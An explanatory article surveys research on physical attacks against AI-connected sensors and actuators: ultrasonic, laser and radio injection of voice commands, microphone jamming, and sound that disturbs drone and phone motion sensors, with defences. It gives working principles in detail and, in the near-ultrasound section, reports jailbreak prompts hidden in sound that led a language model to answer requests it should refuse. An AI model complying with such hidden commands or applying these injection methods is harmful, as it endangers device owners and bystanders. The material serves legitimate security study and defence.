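# Physical attacks on the sensors and actuators of AI systems: microphones, relays and industrial controllers

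## How an AI system senses and acts, and where it can be tampered with

An AI system that heats a building, answers spoken requests or steers a vehicle depends on sensors and actuators as well as a computer. A sensor turns a physical quantity, such as sound or temperature, into an electrical signal and then into numbers. An actuator, such as a motor, valve or heater, turns a command into a physical change. A physical attack interferes with either one, and can make the whole system fail while its software runs exactly as written.

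Much of the research concerns cyber-physical systems, machines in which computers measure and control physical processes, whether or not AI makes the decisions. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, observed that researchers had openly injected false signals into sensors only in laboratories. Industrial plants have been sabotaged outside the laboratory, but mostly by digital means. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems*, give the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that could reprogram controllers in Iranian nuclear facilities.

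### One signal, from the air to the heater

An AI model that manages a room's heating, for example, needs a measurement of the air temperature. A unit on the wall contains a thermistor, a small resistor whose resistance falls as it warms, and a circuit that turns that resistance into a voltage. Together they form the transducer, the part of a sensor that turns a physical stimulus into an analogue signal, which here is a smoothly varying voltage. This voltage is weak and noisy, so an amplifier enlarges it and a filter removes fluctuations too fast to be changes in air temperature. An analogue-to-digital converter (ADC) then holds the voltage steady for an instant, compares it with known levels and outputs a number.

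The number goes to the AI model, software that has learned from past data how the room behaves. The model combines the reading with the weather forecast and the time of day to choose a target temperature. A controller, usually a simpler computer, compares the reading with the target and determines whether to heat the room. In a factory, this would be a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and drives actuators in a fixed, repeated cycle. The controller's output is far too weak to power a heater, so it operates a relay, a switch that opens or closes in response to an electrical signal, and the relay connects the heater to the mains. In other systems, the same output might start a motor that opens a valve. The heater warms the air, which warms the thermistor and produces a new reading. This cycle is a feedback loop, in which the measured result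 of each action determines the next.

Suppose the target is 21 °C and the amplifier outputs 0.1 volts per degree Celsius, so 21 °C gives 2.1 volts. If someone adds a steady 0.3 volts just before the ADC, the reading jumps to 24 °C and the heater stays off. The room cools to 18 °C, where the amplifier's 1.8 volts plus the false 0.3 volts make 2.1 volts. The reading is now 21 °C, so the loop settles, and the room stays three degrees too cold while the log shows the target temperature.

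A feedback loop absorbs a good deal of random noise, but it works by cancelling whatever error its sensor shows, so a false reading turns the correction itself into a disturbance. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe this trade-off in general terms in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security). Adding an AI model to the loop changes this only partly. Models that recognise images or speech often give the right answer despite some corruption of the input, which defeats many crude attacks. However, attackers can search for a signal that the model will misread, using the same optimisation methods that engineers use to train models.

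### Why encryption and signatures do not help

Encryption and digital signatures protect numbers sent between devices. To sign a number, a device computes a tag from the number and a secret key. The receiver uses the tag to check which device sent the number and that nobody has changed it since. This doesn't prevent the attack in the cold room, because the false 0.3 volts arrives before there is a number to sign. The wall unit would sign "21" and the signature would be valid, even though the room was still at 18 °C.

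Giechaskiel and Rasmussen argue that no one can, even in principle, authenticate the conversion of a physical quantity into an analogue one, because a voltage carries no proof of where it came from. Putting the transducer, ADC and processor on one chip with a protected digital output does not remove the problem, and researchers have used sound to disturb motion-sensing chips like this. Later components do not catch the error either. In their 2020 survey, *SoK*, Yan, Shin and colleagues call the inside of a typical sensor a "chain of blind trust", in which each component treats its input as valid and passes the result on.

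Cryptography works on digital links. Attackers have forged the radio messages of tyre-pressure sensors and insulin pumps. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen leave these attacks out of their survey because ordinary cryptography can prevent them.

### The intended response and two unintended ones

Xiao and colleagues describe each component of a sensor by how its output depends on the signals that reach it. The intended response is *y = f(x)*, where *x* is a signal of the right physical kind and within the design range. For a microphone, *x* is sound between 20 Hz and 20 kHz, and *y* is the recording.

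*f′(x)* denotes the sensor's response to a signal of the right kind but outside the design range (the prime marks a variant of *f*, not its derivative). The standard example is a microphone picking up ultrasound, which is sound too high for a person to hear. A signal can also be out of range because it is too strong. Above some maximum, the output stays constant, as when a bright light turns a camera's image pure white.

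Signals of too high a frequency do subtler things. An ideal amplifier multiplies its input by a constant, whereas a real one behaves more like

*f′(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …*

and the squared term creates frequencies that were not in the input. If *x* is the sum of two tones, cos(*ω₁t*) + cos(*ω₂t*), then *x²* contains cos((*ω₁ − ω₂*)*t*), a tone at the difference between them. Two ultrasonic tones 1 kHz apart, neither of them audible, thus leave an ordinary 1 kHz tone in the microphone's electronics. With a single fast wave of height *v*, the squared term contributes a constant, *a₂v²/2*, because the square of a wave never drops below zero. This is one way the wall unit could acquire its 0.3 volts: a radio signal that oscillates millions of times a second leaves a steady voltage behind it, and a filter that removes only fast signals lets a steady one through.

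The ADC has its own weakness, called aliasing. It samples the voltage at a fixed rate *ω_s*, and a signal faster than half that rate appears at the false frequency |*ω − kω_s*|, where *k* is the whole number nearest to *ω/ω_s*. At 1,000 samples a second, a 1,002 Hz signal looks like a 2 Hz signal. The same effect makes carriage wheels on film appear to turn slowly backwards.

The remaining function, *g(z)*, covers energy of a different kind. A laser beam that flickers in the pattern of speech can make a microphone record words nobody has spoken. Sound at the right pitch can shake the tiny moving parts of a motion sensor. Any wire can act as an antenna, most strongly when its length is near a quarter of the radio wavelength. Xiao and colleagues map the possible conversions between seven types of energy (acoustic, optical, mechanical, thermal, magnetic, electromagnetic and electrical) in a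 seven-by-seven grid and look for any path that ends in an electrical signal. The laser's light, for instance, becomes heat in the microphone, then movement, then voltage. They also use *g* for energy that leaks out of a sensor, which matters to eavesdroppers but does not change what the system does.

Real attacks often combine these two responses. For example, a wire picks up a radio wave (*g*), and the amplifier's nonlinearity then converts it into a signal slow enough to be mistaken for a measurement (*f′*). Signals that trigger either response are called out-of-band signals, and using them to add a false signal to a circuit is called signal injection.

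Manufacturers rarely look for such unintended responses. According to Xiao and colleagues, standard tests mostly check a sensor's accuracy with the signals it was built for, tests for radio interference cover limited frequency ranges, and datasheets omit these weaknesses. They add that many unintended responses are too weak to worry about. For example, the micrometre-sized structures inside a motion sensor pick up very little from ordinary radio waves.

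### How the idea developed

Giechaskiel and Rasmussen trace the electromagnetic attacks to a side remark made in 2009. Rasmussen and others were designing a protocol for medical implants that used ultrasound to check how close another device was, and they found that a radio signal could induce a current in the receiver as if sound had arrived. "Ghost Talk", a 2013 paper by Foo Kune and colleagues, was entirely about injecting signals this way and covered heart monitors and implants, among other devices.

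In 2018, Kevin Fu and Wenyuan Xu proposed "transduction attack" as a general name for attacks that exploit the physics of a sensor to manipulate its output. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen preferred "out-of-band signal injection", partly because the older name leaves it unclear whether the wiring between sensor and computer counts. Yan and colleagues, including Fu and Xu, kept "transduction attack" and modeled it mathematically. In their model, each component is a function that feeds the next, and the attack is a deliberate noise term added at one or more stages. They found that they could describe many of the attacks in the literature with five or fewer basic steps.

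Xu also co-wrote the 2025 survey, so it continues that work more than it independently checks it. The surveys' definitions still differ on borderline cases. Yan and colleagues count false laser pulses aimed at a laser scanner as an attack of this kind, but the other two surveys exclude them because a scanner is built to receive laser pulses. Attack counts from different surveys are therefore not directly comparable.

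### Kinds of attack and kinds of access

Jamming overwhelms a sensor so that it reports nothing usable. In the heated room, the reading would jump around or stick at its maximum, and a sensibly programmed controller could detect this and switch to a safe setting. Spoofing makes the sensor report a plausible but false value, like the 21 °C in the log, so it is harder to detect.

Actuators can fail in two corresponding ways. If an attacker blocks the actuator, the controller sends a command to turn on the heat, but the relay stays open and the temperature falls. If an attacker alters the command, the heater may run while the controller records it as off. Lu and colleagues mention both, as blocked channels and injected false commands. An accurate thermometer would eventually reveal either failure, so an attacker who also spoofs the thermometer removes the best evidence of the attack. There is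 little published work on actuators, and sensors dominate the literature so much that Giechaskiel and Rasmussen use the word "sensor" for both through most of their survey.

An attacker's options depend heavily on access. Most laboratory studies assume an attacker who is nearby and never touches the equipment but has studied an identical unit beforehand. Xiao and colleagues give about 20 metres as the longest published range for ultrasound attacks on microphones and 25 metres for laser attacks, though a laser at that distance usually needs a tripod and a steady aim. Radio attacks mostly work at short range and often need bulky, expensive equipment.

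Physical access to the equipment makes an attack much simpler, since a person who can open the wall unit can cut a wire or swap a part. Sending signals along a shared power line requires an intermediate level of access, because the attacker touches the building's wiring but not the device. With supply-chain access, an attacker alters a component during manufacture, shipping or repair, and the owner then installs the altered component. A network intruder can be anywhere, and typically changes the controller's program, its settings or the values and commands it exchanges. Passwords and signatures help protect against network intrusion, but not against injected voltages.

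The categories overlap in practice. Researchers have played malicious audio to a device's microphone through its own loudspeaker, which in principle lets a remote intruder carry out an attack that would otherwise require someone in the room.

### Altered scenes and attacks on the model

A sticker on a road sign can lead a driverless car's image-recognition model to misread the sign, even though the camera records the scene accurately. Xiao and colleagues set such altered scenes aside because they exploit the model and not the sensor. Yan and colleagues make the same distinction with the example of a hairdryer pointed at a thermocouple, a common temperature sensor. The reading is correct for the air next to the sensor but useless as a measure of the wider surroundings. If the sensor controls the heating, the room goes cold just as it would if someone had tampered with the sensor itself. The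 defence is different, however, because no improvement to the thermometer will help against a hairdryer, while a second thermometer across the room might.

General guides to AI security concentrate on purely digital attacks, such as planting bad examples in a model's training data, altering an image file after the camera has produced it, or hiding instructions in text that a language model will read. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), an extended version of a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, sorts attacks into eleven types. Its diagram puts sensors and actuators outside the box marked "Target AI System", as external sources and recipients of data. The one type that depends on a hardware flaw is Rowhammer, which corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells, well after the sensor has produced its data.

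MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit still updates. Its July 2026 version has an entry called "Physical Environment Access", for adversaries who influence a model by gaining access to the place where its data is collected. The catalogue also counts access to that place as a form of access to the model. The entry does not distinguish a sticker in front of a camera from a laser aimed into it, and it covers only the model's inputs, not the relays or motors that act on its outputs. MITRE rates the entry's maturity as "Demonstrated", whereas it rates prompt injection, which uses hidden instructions, as "Realized".

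## Microphones: blocking spoken commands and injecting false ones

Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri act on speech that reaches a microphone. Most phones and smart speakers use a micro-electro-mechanical system (MEMS) microphone, which has moving parts etched onto a chip. Sound enters through a small hole in the case and bends a thin membrane called the diaphragm. The diaphragm and a fixed plate behind it form a capacitor, a component that holds electric charge, and the diaphragm's movement changes the capacitor's voltage. An amplifier then strengthens this signal, a low-pass filter removes frequencies above about 20 kHz, and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) digitizes the result for a speech-recognition model.

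An attacker can block spoken commands or inject commands that nobody in the room has spoken. The evidence for both comes from researchers who attacked their own devices, mostly indoors.

### Silencing a microphone

The simplest way to block a microphone is to plug its sound hole or damage the diaphragm behind it, which takes a few seconds of access to the device. Loud noise from across the room can also drown out a spoken command, but everyone in the room hears it.

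Ultrasonic jamming removes that drawback. The jammer plays noise at frequencies too high for people to hear, and the microphone's electronics shift it down into the range of speech, by a process explained below. Chen, Li and colleagues measured how well this works in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Ultrasonic Microphone Jammer* (2019). They wanted to protect privacy, since a device that disables an assistant can also stop hidden phones from recording a conversation. They played recorded sentences through a loudspeaker at the volume of ordinary talk, recorded them on several phones and ran the recordings through five speech-recognition systems, keeping the best result. Without jamming, about 30% of the words came out wrong. With a commercial jammer one metre away and pointed straight at the phone, the error rate was close to 100%.

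That jammer covered only a narrow area. When the phone was more than about 50 degrees to one side, the error rate fell back to 30–40%. Even inside the beam, a turn of two degrees could change the signal by 5 to 10 decibels, because the waves from the jammer's several emitters cancel in some directions. The team then built a bracelet with emitters facing outwards all the way round, so that the wearer's small movements kept changing those directions. When six volunteers wore it at a table with four phones 0.8 to 1 metre away, the error rate was 75–100%. At 75%, the transcripts had almost nothing in common with the original sentences. With a sheet of paper over the microphone, the error rate stayed above 60%. A plastic case or a cardboard box blocked much of the jamming, but it also made unjammed speech harder to recognise.

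These experiments used recordings, so they show that the words were lost but not how a finished product would react. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) explains that a typical voice-controlled system listens all the time but discards sound too weak to identify, and takes no commands until it recognises a wake word such as "Alexa" or the user presses a button. If a jammer hides the wake word, the device does nothing and gives no error message, just as if nobody had spoken to it. Jamming is harder to notice in a microphone than in a thermometer because silence from a microphone is normal. If the jamming starts after the wake word, the device is more likely to ask the user to repeat the command, or to give up.

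A blocked command is a nuisance for someone who wants a lamp switched on, but it could be much worse for someone who has fallen and is calling for help. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their bracelet might accidentally jam hearing aids and personal emergency devices, and that its effect on them needs more study.

### How an inaudible sound becomes a command

For an input *s*, a microphone circuit outputs roughly

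*a·s + b·s²*

where *b* is small. As the previous section explained, the squared term creates frequencies that were not in the input. An attacker can choose the input so that one of the new frequencies is the sound they want the microphone to record.

Suppose this is a 1 kHz tone. The attacker plays a 30 kHz tone, called the carrier, and makes its strength rise and fall 1,000 times a second. This is amplitude modulation, the method that AM radio uses. If cos(30 kHz) is short for cos(2π × 30,000 × *t*), and likewise for other frequencies, the sound is

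*s* = [1 + cos(1 kHz)] × cos(30 kHz)

Multiplying two cosines gives half of a cosine at the sum of their frequencies plus half of one at the difference. The sound is therefore the same as

*s* = cos(30 kHz) + ½ cos(29 kHz) + ½ cos(31 kHz)

All three frequencies are too high for a person to hear. The first part of the circuit's output, *a·s*, contains only these three, and the low-pass filter removes them.

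The squared part is different:

*s²* = [1 + cos(1 kHz)]² × cos²(30 kHz)

The square of a cosine equals ½ plus half a cosine at twice the frequency, so cos²(30 kHz) is ½ + ½ cos(60 kHz). Everything multiplied by the 60 kHz term stays close to 60 kHz, and the filter removes that too. What remains is

½ [1 + cos(1 kHz)]² = ¾ + cos(1 kHz) + ¼ cos(2 kHz)

The ¾ is a steady voltage, which an audio circuit normally blocks. The next term is the 1 kHz tone the attacker wanted, and the last is an unwanted 2 kHz tone a quarter as strong. The differences between the input frequencies give the same two tones: 31 − 30 and 30 − 29 are both 1 kHz, and 31 − 29 is 2 kHz.

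Speech is a mixture of many tones, so the same process recovers a whole sentence, with some distortion. The filter does not prevent this because the diaphragm and amplifier have already produced a copy of the sentence at ordinary speech frequencies, which the filter is designed to let through.

The square also helps to explain why these attacks have a short range. Sound pressure from a small source roughly halves each time the distance doubles, so its square falls to about a quarter. Air also absorbs ultrasound more than it absorbs speech. Turning up the volume helps only up to a point, because the attacker's loudspeaker also has a squared term, which makes the command audible at high power. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) describes how another group reduced this leak in 2018 by dividing the signal among 61 loudspeakers, reaching about 7.6 metres in open space before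 the command became audible again.

### What DolphinAttack achieved

Zhang and colleagues, at Zhejiang University in China, tried inaudible commands on 16 models of phone, tablet, watch, computer, smart speaker and car, which used seven speech-recognition systems between them. They tested separately whether the sound could wake a device and whether a device that was already awake would recognise a command such as "turn on airplane mode". They counted a trial as a success only if the device got every word right. The attack worked on nearly all the devices. The team's demonstrations included starting a video call on an iPhone and interfering with the navigation system of an Audi.

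The maximum distance varied from 2 to 175 centimetres. An iPhone 4s recognised commands at 175 centimetres and an Amazon Echo at 165, but an iPhone 6 Plus woke only at 2 centimetres and never recognised the command. All the iPhones ran Siri, so the researchers attribute most of the variation to differences in their microphones, amplifiers and filters.

Conditions in these tests favoured the attacker. The device lay on a table facing a specialised ultrasonic loudspeaker, in a laboratory with about 55 decibels of background noise. The team adjusted the signal for each device model and aimed at whichever microphone responded best. Ten centimetres from the loudspeaker, the ultrasound measured 125 decibels, which would be painfully loud at an audible pitch.

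Background noise made longer commands fail first. With recorded office sounds playing, an Apple Watch recognised both "Hey Siri" and "turn on airplane mode" every time. In simulated café noise, it recognised the second command 80% of the time. In street noise, that fell to 30%, although "Hey Siri" still worked 90% of the time. In a separate test, the watch woke reliably at one metre, but a Samsung phone did so only up to 25 centimetres.

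The equipment also affected the range. When the researchers attacked the watch with a phone's own loudspeaker, they placed it 2 centimetres away. A small amplifier and an ultrasonic emitter extended the range to 27 centimetres, so an attacker would still have to stand very close, as in a queue. Song and Mittal (2017) reported in *Inaudible Voice Commands* that, with their own equipment, all attempts succeeded on an Android phone at three metres and 80% succeeded on an Amazon Echo at two metres.

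### Commands carried by light

Sugawara and colleagues developed LightCommands, an attack that converts a recording of a command into changes in the brightness of a laser beam aimed at the hole above the microphone. In their measurements, the microphone's output rose in direct proportion to the size of these changes, so the attack does not depend on the squared term. The microphone's response to the light covered the whole range of human hearing, and a test tone came through without noticeable distortion.

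Light can move a diaphragm by heating it. A thin material expands or bends when light warms it slightly. If the brightness rises and falls 1,000 times a second, the heating does too, and the material vibrates at 1 kHz. Alexander Graham Bell discovered this process, called the photoacoustic effect, in 1880. The voltage across the capacitor changes in the same way whether heat or sound moves the diaphragm.

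The original experiments suggest that this sequence, which Xiao and colleagues present as the explanation of the attack, is only part of it. Sugawara and colleagues opened a microphone and aimed a spot of light 0.2 millimetres wide at its parts in turn. The strongest signal came from the chip that reads the capacitor, where light can produce an electric current directly through the photoelectric effect. After they covered this chip with opaque epoxy, light aimed at it had no effect, but light aimed at the diaphragm still produced a signal. They hypothesised that movement of the diaphragm caused this remaining signal. In an ordinary attack, light entering through the microphone's hole probably reaches both the chip and the diaphragm.

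The researchers tested 17 devices and counted a distance as a success only if a device recognised each of their test commands three times in a row. With the stronger of two beams, eleven devices still responded at the far end of a 50-metre corridor, while the phones and tablets had maximum ranges of between 5 and 20 metres. With a beam no stronger than an ordinary laser pointer's, two smart speakers responded at 110 metres, the longest distance tested and the full length of a second corridor. Sugawara and colleagues write that only the laser's power, the optics and the attacker's aim limit the range, so neither 110 metres nor the 25 metres mentioned in the previous section is a maximum.

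The corridor tests were easier than a real attack, because the device stood still on a tripod with its microphone facing the laser. In a more realistic test, the team aimed the laser down from a bell tower, through a closed double-glazed window, at a smart speaker on a fourth-floor windowsill 75 metres away. The wind made the beam wobble, but the speaker still accepted the command.

For some devices, the attack stopped working quite abruptly as the distance grew. A Google Home Mini, which has cloth over its microphones, recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, 27 of 40 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres.

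Unlike sound, a laser needs a clear line to the microphone. A curtain or a thick cover can block it, and a moving phone is hard to hit. The owner may also notice the spot of light, the device's indicator lights or its spoken reply. An infrared beam leaves no visible spot, but for safety the team tested one only at about 30 centimetres.

### Radio waves and wires

Radio waves can inject a false voice into a microphone's circuit, bypassing the diaphragm. The wire from the microphone to its amplifier acts as an antenna, and the amplifier can recover speech from the radio signal (see the section on temperature sensors for how this works). In their 2013 Ghost Talk experiments, Foo Kune and colleagues injected audio this way into consumer devices one to two metres away. Zhang and colleagues mention that other researchers later used a smartphone's headphone cable as the antenna and gave commands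 to its voice assistant.

Headphone cables are less common now, but attackers can use other routes. *SUAD* (2025), a paper about ultrasound, cites a radio attack on smart speakers and a separate attack on smartphones through a power line. The power-line paper, from 2022, is confusingly titled *GhostTalk*.

### Newer devices and language models

Most of the devices in the DolphinAttack tests are now about ten years old, and companies have begun to connect voice assistants to large language models. Later research on inaudible commands includes *SUAD*, which describes an attack that sends ultrasound through solid material instead of air, and a defence against it. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) uses materials whose internal structure controls the path of sound, which is meant to make the equipment easier to carry and hide.

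The most detailed recent results come from Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sirens' Whisper*. They used near-ultrasound, at the upper edge of human hearing, because ordinary loudspeakers can play it. They recorded the sound with an iPhone 14 Pro, a Redmi Note 12 phone and a Hikvision microphone. In most tests, software transcribed the recording and passed the text to a language model. Two other models took the audio directly.

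Usable speech reached the models from all three devices. When the team added office, restaurant, park or street noise, about 2% to 4% of the words in the transcripts were wrong. In a listening test, 32 volunteers compared background sound alone with background sound that contained a hidden message. They were right between 47.5% and 52.5% of the time, depending on the setting, which is about as accurate as guessing.

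The hidden messages were jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Grok-4, a commercial model from xAI, failed to refuse 78% of them at one metre and 76% at four metres. These percentages depend on the prompt's wording as well as the microphone. When the researchers left out one part of the prompt, the figure fell from 78% to about 18%. The low error rate in the transcripts is therefore better evidence that the microphones are still vulnerable.

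The basic weakness that Zhang and colleagues exploited in 2017 was thus still present in phones released around 2022. Ling and colleagues also delivered longer and more complicated instructions than the short phrases of the early attacks, which matters more when the target is a language model or a robot controlled by one. However, recording the sound first and giving it to a model afterwards bypasses the wake word and any check on who is speaking, so the results do not settle whether a hidden command would make a current version of Alexa or Siri unlock a door. The evidence on lasers is older still, since the devices in the LightCommands tests were on sale by 2019. Later changes to their cases or software may have altered the distances at which the attack works.

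### Defences and their limits

The most direct defence against inaudible commands is a microphone that barely responds to ultrasound. The iPhone 6 Plus, an ordinary product, comes close. The improvement has to be made in the diaphragm or the amplifier, which owners cannot easily replace in devices they already have. A stronger filter is not enough because it acts after the hidden speech has formed. Ling and colleagues found that the iPhone 14 Pro and the Hikvision microphone removed near-ultrasound from their recordings but still recorded the hidden speech. Chen and colleagues saw no reduction in the effect across phones released over about five years, and expected it to persist because more accurate components would make microphones larger and more expensive.

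Improving how a microphone responds to ultrasound would not stop a laser. Sugawara and colleagues suggest blocking the laser with a small barrier in front of the diaphragm, which sound can bend around but a straight beam cannot. The barrier has to be opaque to infrared and ultraviolet as well as visible light. Some manufacturers already cover the chip inside the microphone with opaque resin, but the epoxy experiment suggests that this leaves the diaphragm exposed.

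Software can instead look for traces of the attack in the recording. The squared term leaves distortion in the recovered speech, like the 2 kHz tone in the calculation above. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple machine-learning classifier to tell recovered speech from ordinary speech. It sorted all 14 test recordings correctly, seven of each kind. This is encouraging but very little evidence, since a detector that missed a third of attacks would still catch all seven about one time in 17. The recordings were also all of synthetic voices saying "Hey Siri".

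A second kind of detector compares the speech in a recording with any ultrasound that accompanies it. If the two rise and fall together, the speech probably came from the ultrasound. This works only if the recording preserves the ultrasound, and of the three devices that Ling and colleagues examined, only the Redmi phone preserved it. Filtering in the other two removed the ultrasound but did not stop the attack.

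Laser commands leave different traces, and *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks* (2023) uses machine learning to look for them in the microphone's response. A device with several microphones could also compare their signals, since a voice reaches all of them and a narrow beam reaches only one. Every device in the LightCommands tests had more than one microphone, yet each accepted a command that arrived through just one. Sugawara and colleagues suggested comparing the signals but did not test the idea, and they noted that an attacker might defeat it with several lasers or a wide beam. In another experiment, they injected commands from about 10 metres with a beam wide enough to cover an entire smart speaker.

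Speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to the owner, gave little protection in either set of experiments. On the phones and tablets in the LightCommands tests, it checked only the wake word, so a different voice could speak the rest of the command. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and then played "Hey Siri" in 89 others, and Siri accepted 35 of them. Sugawara and colleagues trained four phones and tablets on one woman's voice and found a synthetic voice that each of them accepted. The smart speakers they tested used voice recognition mainly to personalise answers, and let an unfamiliar voice unlock a door but not buy anything.

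A device can also ask for confirmation before a risky action. Some ask for a spoken PIN, but anyone who overhears it can reuse it. Alexa allowed three wrong attempts before requiring the owner to use a phone app, but one popular smart lock, controlled through Google Assistant, had no limit. The researchers wrote a program that spoke four-digit codes one after another until the door opened, which took at most 36 hours. Commands to open a garage door often needed no PIN.

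Sugawara and colleagues suggest having the assistant ask a simple question that changes each time, which an attacker behind a closed window might not hear. An attacker in the room, or one using a hidden loudspeaker with its own microphone, could hear the question and answer it. Frequent questions would also make the assistant tiresome to use.

Checks that do not rely on speech avoid some of these problems. Siri, for example, required the owner to unlock the phone before it would open a front door. The researchers also used voice commands to unlock two cars linked to assistants, a Tesla and a Ford, and to start the Ford's engine. But the Tesla would not start without its key nearby, and the Ford's engine stopped as soon as they shifted out of "Park".

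## Motion sensors: drones and camera stabilisers disturbed by sound

Drones, self-balancing scooters, phones and many cameras contain two kinds of motion sensor. An accelerometer measures changes in speed, along with the pull of gravity, and a gyroscope measures how fast the device is turning. Most of these sensors are MEMS chips, like the microphones in the previous section. Each contains a tiny mass on springs, which sound of the right pitch can shake even though the chip has no hole to let sound in. All the evidence comes from researchers' own experiments, mostly with a loudspeaker a few centimetres from the sensor.

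### A mass on springs

When an accelerometer speeds up, the mass inside it lags behind and stretches its springs until they pull it along. Newton's second law gives the force on the mass as *F = ma*, and Hooke's law gives the pull of the springs as *F = −kd*, where *k* is their stiffness and *d* is how far the mass has moved. Therefore

*a = −kd/m*

and the chip can work out the acceleration from the displacement. It detects the displacement as a change in capacitance, much as a microphone detects the movement of its diaphragm.

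In a gyroscope, the mass constantly vibrates from side to side. If the chip turns, the mass tends to keep moving in its original direction, so its path bends relative to the chip. This is the Coriolis effect. The bend is proportional to the rate of turn, and the chip measures it as another change in capacitance.

A mass on springs swings most readily at its resonant frequency, which is √(*k/m*)/2π. Sound is a rapid series of small pushes. At most frequencies the pushes soon fall out of step with the mass, but at the resonant frequency each one adds to the movement, like well-timed pushes on a playground swing. The movement can become large enough to look like real acceleration or rotation.

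Stiffer springs raise the resonant frequency, but they also make the sensor less sensitive. A steady acceleration *a* moves the mass by *a*/(2π*f*)², where *f* is the resonant frequency. If *f* is 5,000 Hz, gravity moves the mass only about 10 nanometres. Doubling *f* cuts that to 2.5 nanometres. *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (Son, Shin and colleagues, 2015) reports that manufacturers usually design gyroscopes to resonate above 20 kHz, beyond human hearing, but that some resonate at audible frequencies.

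### How a fast vibration becomes a slow false motion

Sound at these frequencies shakes the mass thousands of times a second, far faster than a drone can move. A filter should therefore remove the disturbance, but *WALNUT* (Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, 2017) identified two ways it can still reach the sensor's output.

One is aliasing, the sampling error that the first section described. Suppose the mass vibrates at 8,003 Hz and the ADC takes 1,000 samples a second. Between samples, the mass completes 8.003 cycles. The eight whole cycles bring it back to where it was, so the mass is only 0.003 of a cycle further on at each sample. The readings trace one complete cycle in about 333 samples, or a third of a second, so the chip reports a 3 Hz rocking motion. At exactly 8,000 Hz, every sample would measure the mass at the same point and the chip would report a constant false motion. A low-pass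 filter before the ADC should prevent this, but in many sensors the filter lets some of the vibration through.

The other way is clipping, in which a vibration too strong for the amplifier makes it flatten the peaks of the signal. When it flattens the upper peaks more than the lower ones, the average of the signal moves away from zero. The filter removes the fast vibration but passes the average, which looks like a steady acceleration. A better filter after the amplifier doesn't help, and the attacker doesn't need to know the sampling rate.

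### How errors build up

A gyroscope measures only the rate of turn, so a controller must add up its readings to estimate which way the machine is pointing. A constant false rate of 0.5° per second becomes a heading error of 10° after 20 seconds. Errors in position grow faster, because the controller adds up acceleration once to get speed and again to get distance. After 20 seconds, a constant false acceleration of one hundredth of gravity produces errors of about 2 metres per second in speed and about 20 metres in position.

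An oscillating error mostly cancels itself out. If the false rotation rate swings between +10° and −10° per second three times a second, the estimated heading only moves back and forth by about one degree. To turn a machine steadily in one direction, an attacker has to bias the error in that direction.

Most vehicles also correct these estimates with other sensors. A magnetometer (an electronic compass) can correct the heading, and satellite navigation can correct the position. Combining readings from several sensors into one estimate is called sensor fusion.

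### The drone study of 2015

Son and colleagues at the Korean university KAIST tested 15 gyroscope models from four manufacturers. They fixed each chip to a frame in a soundproofed chamber, placed an ordinary loudspeaker 10 centimetres away and played pure tones at frequencies up to 30 kHz. Seven models resonated. A motionless chip's readings should barely vary, but at the most disruptive frequency one model's readings varied 31 times as much as in silence. The true number of models that resonate may be higher, because the manufacturers' documents list resonant frequencies for five of the other eight.

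The team then built two drones, each with a different vulnerable gyroscope, and attached a small loudspeaker to each one, 10 centimetres above the sensor. One drone fell in all 20 trials. In the trial the paper describes in detail, that drone was hovering about a metre up when the sound began. It dropped immediately and climbed normally again once the sound stopped.

The drone fell because its flight software did not filter or check the gyroscope's readings before using them. The software compared the readings with the pilot's commands and adjusted the rotors to reduce the difference. It also reacted to the change from one reading to the next, which was very large when the readings jumped about. As a result, its commands to the rotors swung between their maximum and minimum values, and the pilot's commands had little effect.

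The sound did not disturb the second drone's flight. It affected the gyroscope only around the vertical axis, which governs heading, and the drone also had a magnetometer to measure heading.

The paper gives a possible attack distance of 37.58 metres, which the researchers calculated but did not test. They found that the first drone crashed at sound levels down to about 108.5 decibels, then calculated the distance at which sound from a loudspeaker producing 140 decibels at one metre would still reach that level. The formula accounts only for the spreading of sound, and leaves out wind, absorption by the air and the difficulty of aiming at a moving drone. For the loudspeaker they used, the formula gives a distance of about 17 centimetres.

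### From disruption to control: WALNUT

Sound can make a motion sensor useless, as a falling drone shows. To find out whether an attacker could also choose the sensor's readings, Trippel and colleagues tested two copies each of 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers, again with a loudspeaker 10 centimetres away. Fifteen models (75%) gave fluctuating false readings, the kind that aliasing produces, and 13 (65%) gave steady false readings, the kind that clipping produces. Many did both, and only three, all car sensors from the same manufacturer, did neither. Two more of that manufacturer's car sensors responded, but with errors of no more than 0.15 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. One accelerometer from another company was wrong by 7.9 g. The researchers noticed that most of the unaffected sensors were larger.

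The researchers varied the sound to make motionless chips produce readings that spelled "WALNUT" when plotted on a graph. They could control the readings indefinitely through clipping, but control through aliasing lasted tens of seconds on sensors connected to a precise ADC and only one or two seconds on chips with a built-in ADC, whose timing was less regular.

They also attacked finished products. Sound made a motionless fitness tracker count 2,100 steps in about 40 minutes. In another test, an app on a smartphone steered a toy car according to the phone's tilt. A sound file played through the phone's own loudspeaker disturbed its accelerometer and made the car drive forwards, stop and reverse. An attacker can do this without being near the phone if they have a way to make it play the file.

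Some product cases protect motion sensors from sound better than others. Son and colleagues argued that a phone containing one of the gyroscopes they had found vulnerable would be safe because of its compact casing. But when Trippel and colleagues tested two Samsung phones with the same model of accelerometer, the false reading reached 2 g in one phone, about the same as on the bare chip, and 0.4 g in the other.

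### Listening to the victim's motor

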